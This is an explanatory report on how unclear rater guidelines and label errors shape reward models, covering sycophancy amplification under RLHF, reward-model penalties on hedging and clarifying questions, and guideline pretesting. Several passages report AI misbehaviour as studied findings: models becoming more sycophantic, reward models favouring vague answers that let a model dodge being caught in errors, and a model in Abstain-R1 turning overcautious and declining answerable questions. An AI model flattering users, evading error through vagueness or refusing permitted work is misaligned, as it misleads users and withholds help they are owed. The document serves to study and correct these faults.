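Agreement is highest where everyone misreads the guideline, so a developer who chose among these datasets by agreement would pick the worst one. The datasets with random flips and with mixed readings differ in agreement by only about three percentage points, although only one of them ranks the responses correctly. Correcting agreement for chance doesn't change the order of the datasets.

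High agreement between raters limits how much random error a dataset can contain, but not how often raters misread the guidelines. If two raters agree 82% of the time, random flips can affect at most 10% of labels, because a higher rate would produce more disagreement even on the clearest pairs.

Majority voting reduces the noise from random flips but increases the bias from a common misreading. With five raters per pair, B wins 81% of majority votes in the dataset with random flips, up from 68% of single labels. In the dataset with mixed readings, A wins 72%, up from 62%. Adding raters pushes the result towards 100% for whichever response more than half of them favour.

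Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers also commonly filter out or down-weight items with high disagreement. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs on which three raters agree. With random flips, 35% of the pairs remain and 91% of those favour B, a clear improvement. With mixed readings, 29% remain and 81% of those favour A. If everyone misreads the guideline, 73% remain and nearly all of them are wrong.

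Filtering also changes what the dataset contains. Suppose one pair in ten involves a clarifying question and raters interpret the guideline differently on those pairs, while they split 95 to 5 on the rest. After filtering, fewer than 4% of the remaining pairs involve a clarifying question, so the reward model has fewer examples of the case the guideline left unclear.

### What a reward model learns from pooled readings

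The pooled labels give the mixed group a score gap of 0.49, which is smaller than the weighted average of the two readings' gaps (0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.76). The two figures differ because each label records only which response a rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how different readings affect a reward model when there are more than two responses. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, and give raters who interpret the instructions differently as an example. They prove that a reward model trained on preferences with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here means a response's average chance of beating a randomly chosen response. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn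 uniformly at random, and a model free to give each response any score.

Their proofs include a three-option example whose numbers can be applied to the fever question. In this version, one response asks a clarifying question, one tells the parent to follow the packet, and one tells the parent to ask a pharmacist. 60% of raters think the clarifying question is excellent and 40% think it is worthless. Each rater always chooses the response they value more.

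| Response | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the child's weight | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| "Follow the packet" | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The clarifying question has more than twice the average value of either alternative and beats each of them 60 to 40. But the packet response beats the pharmacist response 90 to 10, which gives it the highest Borda count. (The count treats a response as tying with itself, so the clarifying question gets (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57.) The fitted scores imply that raters would choose the packet response over the clarifying question 54% of the time, but only 40% do. No set of three scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores only approximate them.

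Without the pharmacist response, the clarifying question would rank first. A response that nobody much wants can therefore determine which of the others ranks first. In practice, how many such responses there are depends on the language models that wrote them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from choices alone. Suppose an answer giving a single dose is worth 0 to everyone. If a clarifying question is worth 3 to half of raters and −1 to the rest, it is better on average. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, it is worse. Raters split evenly in both cases, so their choices don't show which response has the higher average value.

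Average value is a sensible target when raters have different needs. If some raters have misread the guideline, the developer wants the values of those who read it as intended, and including the others in the average is itself a mistake. Both standards favour the clarifying question in this example, but the reward model ranks it second.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A language model's final training can make it regularly give a kind of response that scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. A standard version of this training rewards high scores and penalizes movement away from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the known solution to this optimization problem, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means the training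 favors high scores more strongly.

Suppose 45% of raters misread "helpful", just past the turning point. A's share of the labels is then 51.5%, and its lead is 0.06. If the starting model gives the single dose half the time, training at β = 1 raises that to 51.5%, the same as A's share of the labels. At β = 10 it reaches 65%. At β = 50 it reaches 95%, so the trained model rarely asks for the child's weight even though raters were almost evenly divided.

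Developers can also use best-of-N, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the starting model gives the single dose 20% of the time and the responses differ in no other way that affects the score, a single-dose response is chosen 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% with 16. The size of A's lead makes no difference here, because any lead gives it the highest score. Real responses differ in many other ways, which would weaken the effect.

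Shapira and colleagues study when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that under light training, a behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it score higher on average than responses that don't. Under heavy training, a few responses with extreme scores can reverse this effect. A behaviour that the starting model almost never shows can increase only slightly at first.

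They tested the prediction with public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of an average score gap predicts which way behaviour will change. The experiment didn't trace the gaps to raters' labels, so it doesn't show where they came from.

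### Measured effects of random label errors

Experiments that corrupt labels at random mostly agree with the arithmetic. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of Anthropic's 2022 data and trained two reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy was still above 61% when 30% were swapped. The average score gap shrank much faster, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss most of the change. The gap had halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts about 25% for small gaps.

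The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, the smaller model changed its choice on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30% with the narrowest score gaps changed its choice on 40%, close to the 44% from swapping half of all labels at random. If guidelines are hardest to apply to close pairs, errors caused by unclear wording will do more damage than the same number of misclicks.

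Random labelling errors may introduce bias as well as noise, which makes the two harder to separate. In the smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. As the labels carried less information about quality, the model's scores depended more on length, which is easy to detect.

Raters are unlikely to catch such errors afterwards. Wu also asked 50 people to choose between responses and then, on 200 occasions, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of cases, they justified choosing the rejected response without objecting. So a rater's explanation for an old label is weak evidence that the label records their actual choice.

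Other reward model experiments also found moderate losses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making 25% of labels random lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Safety scores barely changed, while reasoning scores fell from 80.4% to 72.2%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer. Reward models still improved with more data roughly as predicted, although the theory requires more comparisons when labels are noisy. This was the most favourable test possible, because the errors came from the same formula that the training assumes.

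*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures for how flipped labels affect a trained language model. The models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference labels without a separate reward model. Each model trained on partly flipped labels was compared head-to-head with one trained on the original labels, so a score of 50% would mean the two did equally well. The score was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and a reward model judged the comparisons, so the exact figures may not hold for larger systems.

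Errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped labels according to features of the responses, such as length. On a cleaned version of Anthropic's data, flipping 10% of labels cut a DPO model's win rate against its starting model from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy at picking the better response fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%. On another dataset, flipping the same share of labels lowered the win rate by only seven points. Xu and colleagues used different models and judges from Luo and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much of the damage came from the pattern.

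Errors in preference labels may do less harm than errors in answer keys. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training on problems with checkable answers and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the key rose, with no safe level of error. Improved training algorithms did little to help.

### Whether better noise models solve the problem

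Researchers who study noisy labels could reply that a developer doesn't need to assume errors cancel out, because the training method can estimate them. Xu and colleagues have the strongest results. Their method gives each pair its own probability ε of having a flipped label and estimates ε from features such as length and how confident the model is. If p is the true chance that a rater prefers the recorded choice, the chance of seeing that label is:

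(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

When 40% of labels were flipped in a pattern, a small model trained this way picked the better response 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for the next best method. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data and correct estimates of ε, the method gives the same result as training on clean labels.

Labels alone may not be enough to determine ε. In the mixed-readings example, 62% of raters choose A. This would happen if 62% prefer A and no labels flip, if 80% prefer A and 30% of labels flip, or if 20% prefer A and 70% of labels flip. The last case matches the intended reading, but the 62% figure is equally consistent with all three.

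Xu and colleagues assume that a rater first forms a true preference, which an outside factor such as distraction or tampering then corrupts. A rater who has misread the guideline doesn't fit this assumption, because the label records what they meant to choose.

Luo and colleagues give each label a weight instead. Their method uses the label as given at a weight of 1, ignores it at 0.5 and reverses it at 0. It lowers the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the partly trained model's predictions. With 10–30% of labels randomly flipped, its models scored 53–55% against the benchmark, far better than ordinary DPO. Correcting the added flips can't explain all of that gain, since the method also scored 52.8% without them.

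Their theory relies on the initial model pointing in the right direction, and they acknowledge that flipped labels tied to some feature can prevent this even when they are a minority. They also note that reversing every label and every weight leaves the fit equally good, so the method has to start by treating the labels as reliable. In the fever example, a model fitted to the mixed labels favours A. The labels for B contradict it, and these mostly come from raters who understood the guideline. Giving them less weight would increase A's lead.

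In Luo and colleagues' simulations, correction helped little in such cases. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, ordinary fitting missed the true direction by about 34 degrees and the best correction missed by 32, compared with 9 for a model trained on correct labels. They also calculated that, for a pair with a gap of 1.39, even someone who already knew the true preferences would be wrong at least 20% of the time about whether a single label had been flipped.

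Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each response, rather than treating disagreement as error. A wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. They tested the model on Anthropic's data after using a language model to relabel half the pairs by the opposite criterion, which mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. One version of the new model did so for 13% when the researchers used the low end of each range, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

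That cautious rule suits harmful requests, where a response that some raters strongly reject is probably one to avoid. It could work badly on the fever question. In the three-response example, the low end of the range is 0 for the clarifying question, 1 for the packet and 2 for the pharmacist, so the rule would rank the clarifying question last. The range shows that raters disagreed, but a person still has to decide which of them read the guideline correctly.

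*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which proposes another correction, describes learning from errors that vary with the item as an open problem. At least for misread guidelines, developers can collect the missing information. Suppose 50 people who know the intended reading each label one pair like the fever example, and 40 choose B. The 95% range for A's share is about 9% to 31%, which rules out the 62% in the main dataset. A developer could use that result to estimate the 70% flip rate and correct the other labels, but only for the kinds of pairs that the 50 people labelled.

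## Checking a reward model for penalties on hedging and clarifying questions

Raters who take "helpful" to mean "answers at once" are likely to mark down responses that hedge or ask a clarifying question. A developer can look for this penalty in the preference labels or in the scores of the reward model trained on them. The two checks use different methods, and a penalty that is small in the labels can be large in the scores.

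### How the two audits work

An audit of the labels is a regression with three steps:

1. Describe each pair by how its responses differ, for example whether only one of them hedges and how many more words one has than the other.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from those differences.
3. Read off how much a feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

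In symbols, let z be how much more response A shows the feature than response B, and d the number of extra words in A. The regression fits the constants a, b and c in:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × z + c × d))

If b is negative, raters chose responses with the feature less often than response length would predict. The formula has to include length because raters often favour longer responses, and a response that asks a question instead of answering is usually short.

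The analyst can choose the features in advance or have a program find them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) had a program find them in seven public datasets. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to account for each difference with a few of 32 possible features. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from five pairs that showed it strongly. The researchers kept a description only if a second model, using the description alone, could tell reasonably well which response had the feature in 300 other pairs.

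An audit of the reward model uses matched responses:

1. Take a prompt and write a response to it.
2. Make a copy that differs only in the feature, for example by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but" at the start.
3. Score both versions, repeat over many prompts and compare the scores.

The regression can't rule out that raters disliked something else about hedged responses, such as more frequent mistakes. Matched responses rule this out because both versions give the same answer. But they test only the finished reward model, so they don't show whether it learned the penalty from raters or developed it in training.

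Both audits also depend on suitable pairs. If no response in a dataset asks a question, the labels contain no information about how raters judge questions.

### Hedging in the labels

In an early audit, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected phrases that language models use to weaken a claim ("I'm not sure, maybe") or strengthen it ("I'm 100% certain"), then counted them in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. When one text in a pair had a weakening phrase and the other was plain, raters chose the weakened text 9% less often.

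Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). Raters therefore favoured plain statements over displays of confidence, and they also slightly penalised expressions of doubt.

Movva and colleagues found a larger effect in Anthropic's 2022 data, for a feature they describe as expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of giving a direct and specific answer. Responses that showed this feature more than their rival won 14 percentage points less often than responses that showed it less. If the two win rates add up to 100%, the less direct response wins about 43% of the time, which is a score gap of only 0.28 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Strong training (β = 10 in the earlier formula) could still cut a model's hedging from half of its responses to about 6%, if nothing else distinguished hedged responses from direct ones.

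The other datasets show how much the result depends on the setting. In the table, Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote for one of two models' answers, Community Alignment contains ratings of conversations about values, and the Reddit data uses votes on people's comments.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
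| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definite answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging and tentative language | +3 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 | 12% |
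| Reddit | Definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

Effects of one to three points may be due to chance. Most of the larger ones are penalties on hedging, but PRISM's raters marked down both responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering and responses that gave definite opinions. Many of PRISM's conversations are about subjects such as abortion and religion, where raters may welcome a firm opinion less than a firm statement of fact.

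Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so their audit provides little evidence about hedges on plain questions of fact. Their features also explain Anthropic's labels unusually poorly, missing much of what drove the raters' choices. On that dataset, the features achieved only 30% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena.

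### Hedging in reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model trained on the four datasets they had searched. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with responses built around common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86.

If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements means the plain statement would win more than 99% of the time. In the labels, raters preferred plain text only slightly. The comparison is rough, because the labels cover long texts on many subjects while the test used short answers about capitals, but it suggests that a reward model can penalize hedging far more heavily than its raters did.

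A later audit separates the hedge from the quality of the answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took questions with known answers and wrote correct and wrong responses, each in a plain version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). They argue that a reward model able to judge the task should rank the four in this order:

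correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

A reward model can apply a small penalty when a correct answer includes an unnecessary hedge, since the answer is more useful without it. A hedge should raise the score of a wrong answer, because it warns the user to check. A correct answer should score above a wrong one even when it is hedged.

All five reward models tested broke this order. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The two right-hand columns of the table below show averages across four sets of questions, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and mixed reasoning.

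| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, yet it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. DeBERTa, the older model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy, probably because it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones to begin with.

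The penalty also varied with the subject. A reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, but AllenAI-Llama-8B did so for 63% of general knowledge questions and only 6% of mathematics questions. A developer who tests a reward model on one kind of question could easily miss the problem or overstate it.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty on hedging without collecting new labels. They compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The loss of accuracy from hedging shrank to less than two points in four models, and DeBERTa became slightly more accurate with hedged answers than with plain ones. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

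The correction doesn't teach a reward model when doubt is justified. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer. They then measured how strongly a reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question itself. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the Llama model, those directions apparently carried useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

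### Vague answers are a separate problem

A vague response makes no specific claim, whether or not it hedges. "I'm not sure, but the dose depends on weight" is hedged but specific. "Give a suitable amount and keep an eye on your child" is vague, even though it expresses no uncertainty.

An audit that treats hedging and vagueness as one feature could miss both effects, because reward models seem to score them in opposite ways. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) defined vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In one of their examples, a vague list of the benefits of exercise includes "supports health", while the specific version says that exercise reduces visceral fat. They had a language model rewrite responses to make them vaguer, then rewrite those again to make them specific. Because both versions had been rewritten,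 any stray effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

For each feature, the study compared four reward models' scores on 100 pairs with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the people on more than half of the vagueness pairs and favoured the vague version much more often than the people did. Most of the questions came from researchers asking about scientific papers, where a specific answer is plainly better, so the gap may be smaller for everyday questions.

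Across the five features in the study (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People were slightly put off by features that raised the model's scores. A strong bias in a reward model's scores therefore doesn't prove that its raters had the same bias, which matters when tracing the cause of a penalty.

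The two biases could also work together. A language model that loses points for "I'm not sure" and gains them for generalities can avoid being caught in an error by giving vague answers. No experiment here tests this in a trained model, and the studies of hedging and vagueness used different reward models. Still, a developer who sees hedges disappear during training should check whether vague answers have replaced them.

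Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by adding training pairs in which a vague response loses to a better one. Disagreement with people's judgements of vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. The same treatment slightly increased disagreement over lists and flattery, because the reward models had not been overrating those features.

### Clarifying questions in the labels

Movva and colleagues found that in Anthropic's data, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised the win rate by seven points, half the size of the effect for uncertainty. They describe both effects as a consistent preference against uncertainty and clarifying questions.

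Their full list of features is less consistent than that. Responses with specific details, including well-aimed clarifying questions, gained six points. Asking the user "why" and avoiding generic "tell me more" questions each gained four. Asking for clarification instead of giving substantive advice gained three, which seems to contradict the main result. Some of these effects are small enough to be due to chance, but together they suggest that raters objected more to empty questions than to questions in general. That would fit Anthropic's worked example of a needless question about two pets.

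The Chatbot Arena results are even less certain. Asking questions or giving caveats before answering lowered the win rate by 4 points, and answering immediately without questions lowered it by 3. These can't both be penalties on the same choice, so the descriptions must reflect other differences between the responses.

Matched responses are harder to write for questions than for hedges, because a response that asks for a child's weight can't give the same answer as one that states a dose. A developer can instead match the prompts by writing two versions, one in which the parent gives the child's weight and one in which the parent leaves it out. The reward model then scores the same two responses, the question and the single dose, after each prompt. The question should score higher than the dose only when the weight is missing.

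Suppose a reply asking for the child's weight scores 2.0 points below a reply giving a dose when the parent has already stated the weight, and 0.5 points below when the parent hasn't. The missing weight affects the scores, since the gap narrows by 1.5 points, but a general penalty on questions still puts the dose first. If the gap were 2.0 points in both cases, the missing weight would have no effect on it. These two faults need different training data, and a single average penalty on questions wouldn't distinguish them.

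### Judging a question by what happens next

A rater who sees only the next response has to imagine what a clarifying question would lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this makes the question's value hard to judge and biases raters towards answers that are complete but presumptuous. In the fever medicine pair, Response A contains a dose, but Response B doesn't yet, and its benefit appears only after the parent has replied.

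They propose continuing the conversation for one more exchange before anyone labels it. The rater answers the clarifying question based on what they had meant, sees the model's next response, and then judges whether the completed conversation met the request. In the fever example, the rater would compare A's single dose with a dose based on the child's actual weight. Several raters with different needs do this for each prompt, and the response that satisfies the most raters wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

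The researchers tested the idea with simulated users instead of human raters. They used factual questions for which earlier annotators had recorded different correct answers, and assumed that each answer was the one a different user wanted. A model played each user and replied to the clarifying question. The table shows each system's F1 score on 1,960 questions. A higher score means that more users got the answer they wanted, with fewer wrong answers. The last two systems started from the second and always ask a question before answering.

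| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Learns to ask from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then trained on two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model, trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single responses, improved one system, made another slightly worse and barely changed the third. Two-turn labels added four to six points over that model.

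However, the comparison changes more than the number of turns. The two-turn labels came from checking the final answer against a known correct one, on the same kind of question as the test, while the reward model was an off-the-shelf model trained on general conversations. Some of the gain may therefore come from access to the correct answers. Another method in the study also took the next exchange into account, but ranked questions by how probable they made the correct answer. With Llama 2 it scored 27.2, below the single-turn reward model, so taking the next exchange into account wasn't enough by itself.

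Zhang and colleagues also trained systems to choose between asking a question and answering directly, which proved harder than learning what to ask. With Llama 2, 53.7% of the system's choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices made in the same proportions. The system was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right (61.9%, compared with 55.4%).

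The argument about single-turn judging is still persuasive, even if every rater understands the guideline. A rater who knows that "helpful" means "gets the parent to the right dose" must still guess whether the parent would answer a clarifying question and how the model would use the answer.

### Whether current models ask when they should

Underspecified questions are common enough for this to matter. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to classify questions from several standard tests, and it labelled between 16% and just over half of them underspecified. Models answered those questions less accurately, and improved when the researchers filled in the missing details.

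*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes a common failure in which language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Other tests from 2026 find that models sometimes ask too much and sometimes too little. In *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with details removed, GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models asked too little most often, in 31% of such trials. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the agent failed the task.

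*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on one scale. Each model talked to a simulated user whose question had several possible meanings, and it could ask up to five questions before answering. The model gained a point for settling on the right meaning and lost points for long output and for questions that didn't help. The researchers then compared its total with a reference strategy's. In the last column, 0 means the model did as well as the reference, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately.

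| Model | Found the right meaning | Average clarifying turns | Shortfall from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71% | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.002 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asked clarifying questions and usually guessed the wrong meaning. K2Think V2 asked about four times per conversation and lost most of its points for the length of its output. The best model in the table gained less than half of what good questions could have added. Stronger models have appeared since. Real users are also less patient and less clear than the cooperative simulated user in this test. When Ta and colleagues made the simulated user vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked nearly twice as often and found the right meaning slightly less often.

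These results don't show that preference labels are the cause, because developers use several training methods and publish little about them. But they do show that removing every penalty on questions would be a mistake. Studies of hand-designed rewards support this conclusion. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that received no penalty for declining to answer answerable questions became much too cautious, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. *When and What to Ask* (2026) assigns a reward of −2.0 for answering before the model has the facts it needs, −0.8 for a question that misses the point, and up to +1.0 for a question that covers everything missing. The score in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalises irrelevant questions more heavily later in a conversation than early on, because a constant penalty would favour models that make assumptions.

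If a guideline doesn't explain when a model should ask a clarifying question, each rater decides how heavily to penalize one. An audit should therefore compare the reward model's penalty with the one the developer intended, which will be small when the question asks for a fact missing from the prompt and larger when the user has already supplied the answer.

### Why raters might favour direct answers

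None of these studies varied the guidelines given to raters, so none shows that unclear wording caused the penalties. Movva and colleagues also say that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them. Several other explanations fit the evidence.

Raters may simply like direct answers. The best evidence is the Reddit data, because people who vote on comments aren't following a labelling guideline. Definite, unqualified answers gained eight points. Concise, direct advice that didn't ask for clarification gained 31, although that feature combines brevity with not asking. Comments that asked no follow-up questions lost nine points, so Reddit's voters weren't against questions in general. They were also mostly reading replies to somebody else's problem, so they had less to gain from a question than the person who posted the problem. The data shows that people can favour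 unqualified answers without any guideline to misread, but not how far a clear guideline would change their choices.

Raters may also lack the time or knowledge to check facts, and so treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to obscure questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on plain or confidently worded answers about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. This is sensible for a user, but a rater who does the same when choosing between two answers will reward an overconfident model. If this explains the penalty on hedging, the penalty should be largest on claims that raters can't check, and should shrink when they have time to search. The audits didn't test either prediction.

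Hedged answers may also deserve to lose, because models hedge more when they are likely to be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked models from 2023 to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, answers with strengthening phrases were right 53% of the time and those with weakening phrases 32%. Suppose raters compare one answer of each kind, always choose a correct answer over a wrong one, and pick at random when both are right or both are wrong. If the two answers' chances of being right are independent, the hedged answer wins:

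0.32 × 0.47 + 0.5 × (0.32 × 0.53 + 0.68 × 0.47) ≈ 0.40

The confident answer wins the other 60%. This gap of about 21 points is larger than the 14 points in Anthropic's data, even though the raters in the calculation are indifferent to hedging. The calculation can't directly explain Movva and colleagues' result, because they excluded questions with objectively correct answers. But it shows that accurate judgements can produce labels that penalise hedging. A reward model trained on such labels may learn the shortcut that hedged answers are bad and apply it even to correct ones, which is the fault Fein and colleagues found.

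The feature "expresses uncertainty/deflects" is another source of doubt because it covers both a response that gives a dose with a caution and one that changes the subject. Raters who read the guidelines as intended should reject the second. In the PKU data, where one feature describes hedging without mentioning refusals, hedged responses gained three points. A developer who repeats the audit should label hedged answers and evasions separately, then manually check a sample of the pairs that contribute most to each result.

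An unclear guideline could still contribute alongside any of these causes. Anthropic's instruction to choose the "more helpful and honest" response didn't rank the two qualities, so a rater who liked confident answers could favour them without breaking a rule. Raters also had no instruction on how to treat claims they didn't have time to verify. And if even a minority of raters took "helpful" to mean "answers at once", they could have shifted the pooled labels against hedges and clarifying questions, as the arithmetic of mixed readings shows.

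Unclear instructions could also lead raters to favour hedging, so a developer shouldn't assume that they always favour the direct answer. OpenAI listed gaps in its raters' instructions as a possible cause of excessive hedging in GPT-4.

Comparing datasets collected under different guidelines can't isolate the guidelines' effect, because the prompts, raters and responses differ too. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, yet Movva and colleagues found different features in each dataset. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed in tone and in whether they answered at all, while Community Alignment's came from one model told to produce answers with diverse values. To isolate the effect of a guideline, a developer needs a randomized comparison of two guideline wordings on the same response pairs.

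## Pretesting a guideline with cognitive interviews

Cognitive interviews are one way to find out which words in a guideline need changing, before a randomized comparison tests whether two wordings lead to different labels. In survey research, a person answers a draft question and then explains how they understood it and reached their answer. For a labelling guideline, a rater labels a few response pairs under the draft and explains the choices. The explanations can reveal a misreading that all the raters share, which agreement statistics can't detect.

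Eckman and colleagues suggest that such testing could improve labelling instructions, and note that survey teams often spend weeks or months drafting and revising their questions. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter say that machine learning lacks pretesting protocols for labelling, so most of the advice below is adapted from surveys.

### Thinking aloud and probing

Survey researchers and psychologists developed cognitive interviewing in the 1980s. In one of its two main techniques, thinking aloud, people say what they are thinking as they do a task. The technique comes from Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who described in 1980 how psychologists could use it to study thinking. The interviewer gives instructions at the start and afterwards only reminds the person to keep talking. Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003) explain that the interviewer should then have little influence on what the person says.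 In the other technique, verbal probing, the interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as what a word meant to the person.

Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a how-to guide for survey researchers, gives an example of thinking aloud. A participant who is asked how many times they have talked to a doctor in the last 12 months wonders whether to count a neighbour who is a doctor, their children's visits to a paediatrician, and a chiropractor. The technique's main strength is that interviewers don't have to think of such cases in advance. Interviewers also need little training. However, many people find thinking aloud unnatural and just give their answer, even after practising on an easy task such as counting the windows in their home. Others wander off the subject, so the interview covers fewer questions.

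Probing is easier for participants and lets the interviewer ask directly about a doubtful word. The main risk is that a probe suggests an answer. Interviewers can write probes in advance, so that everyone gets the same ones, or make them up in response to what the participant says. Willis thinks a mixture works best.

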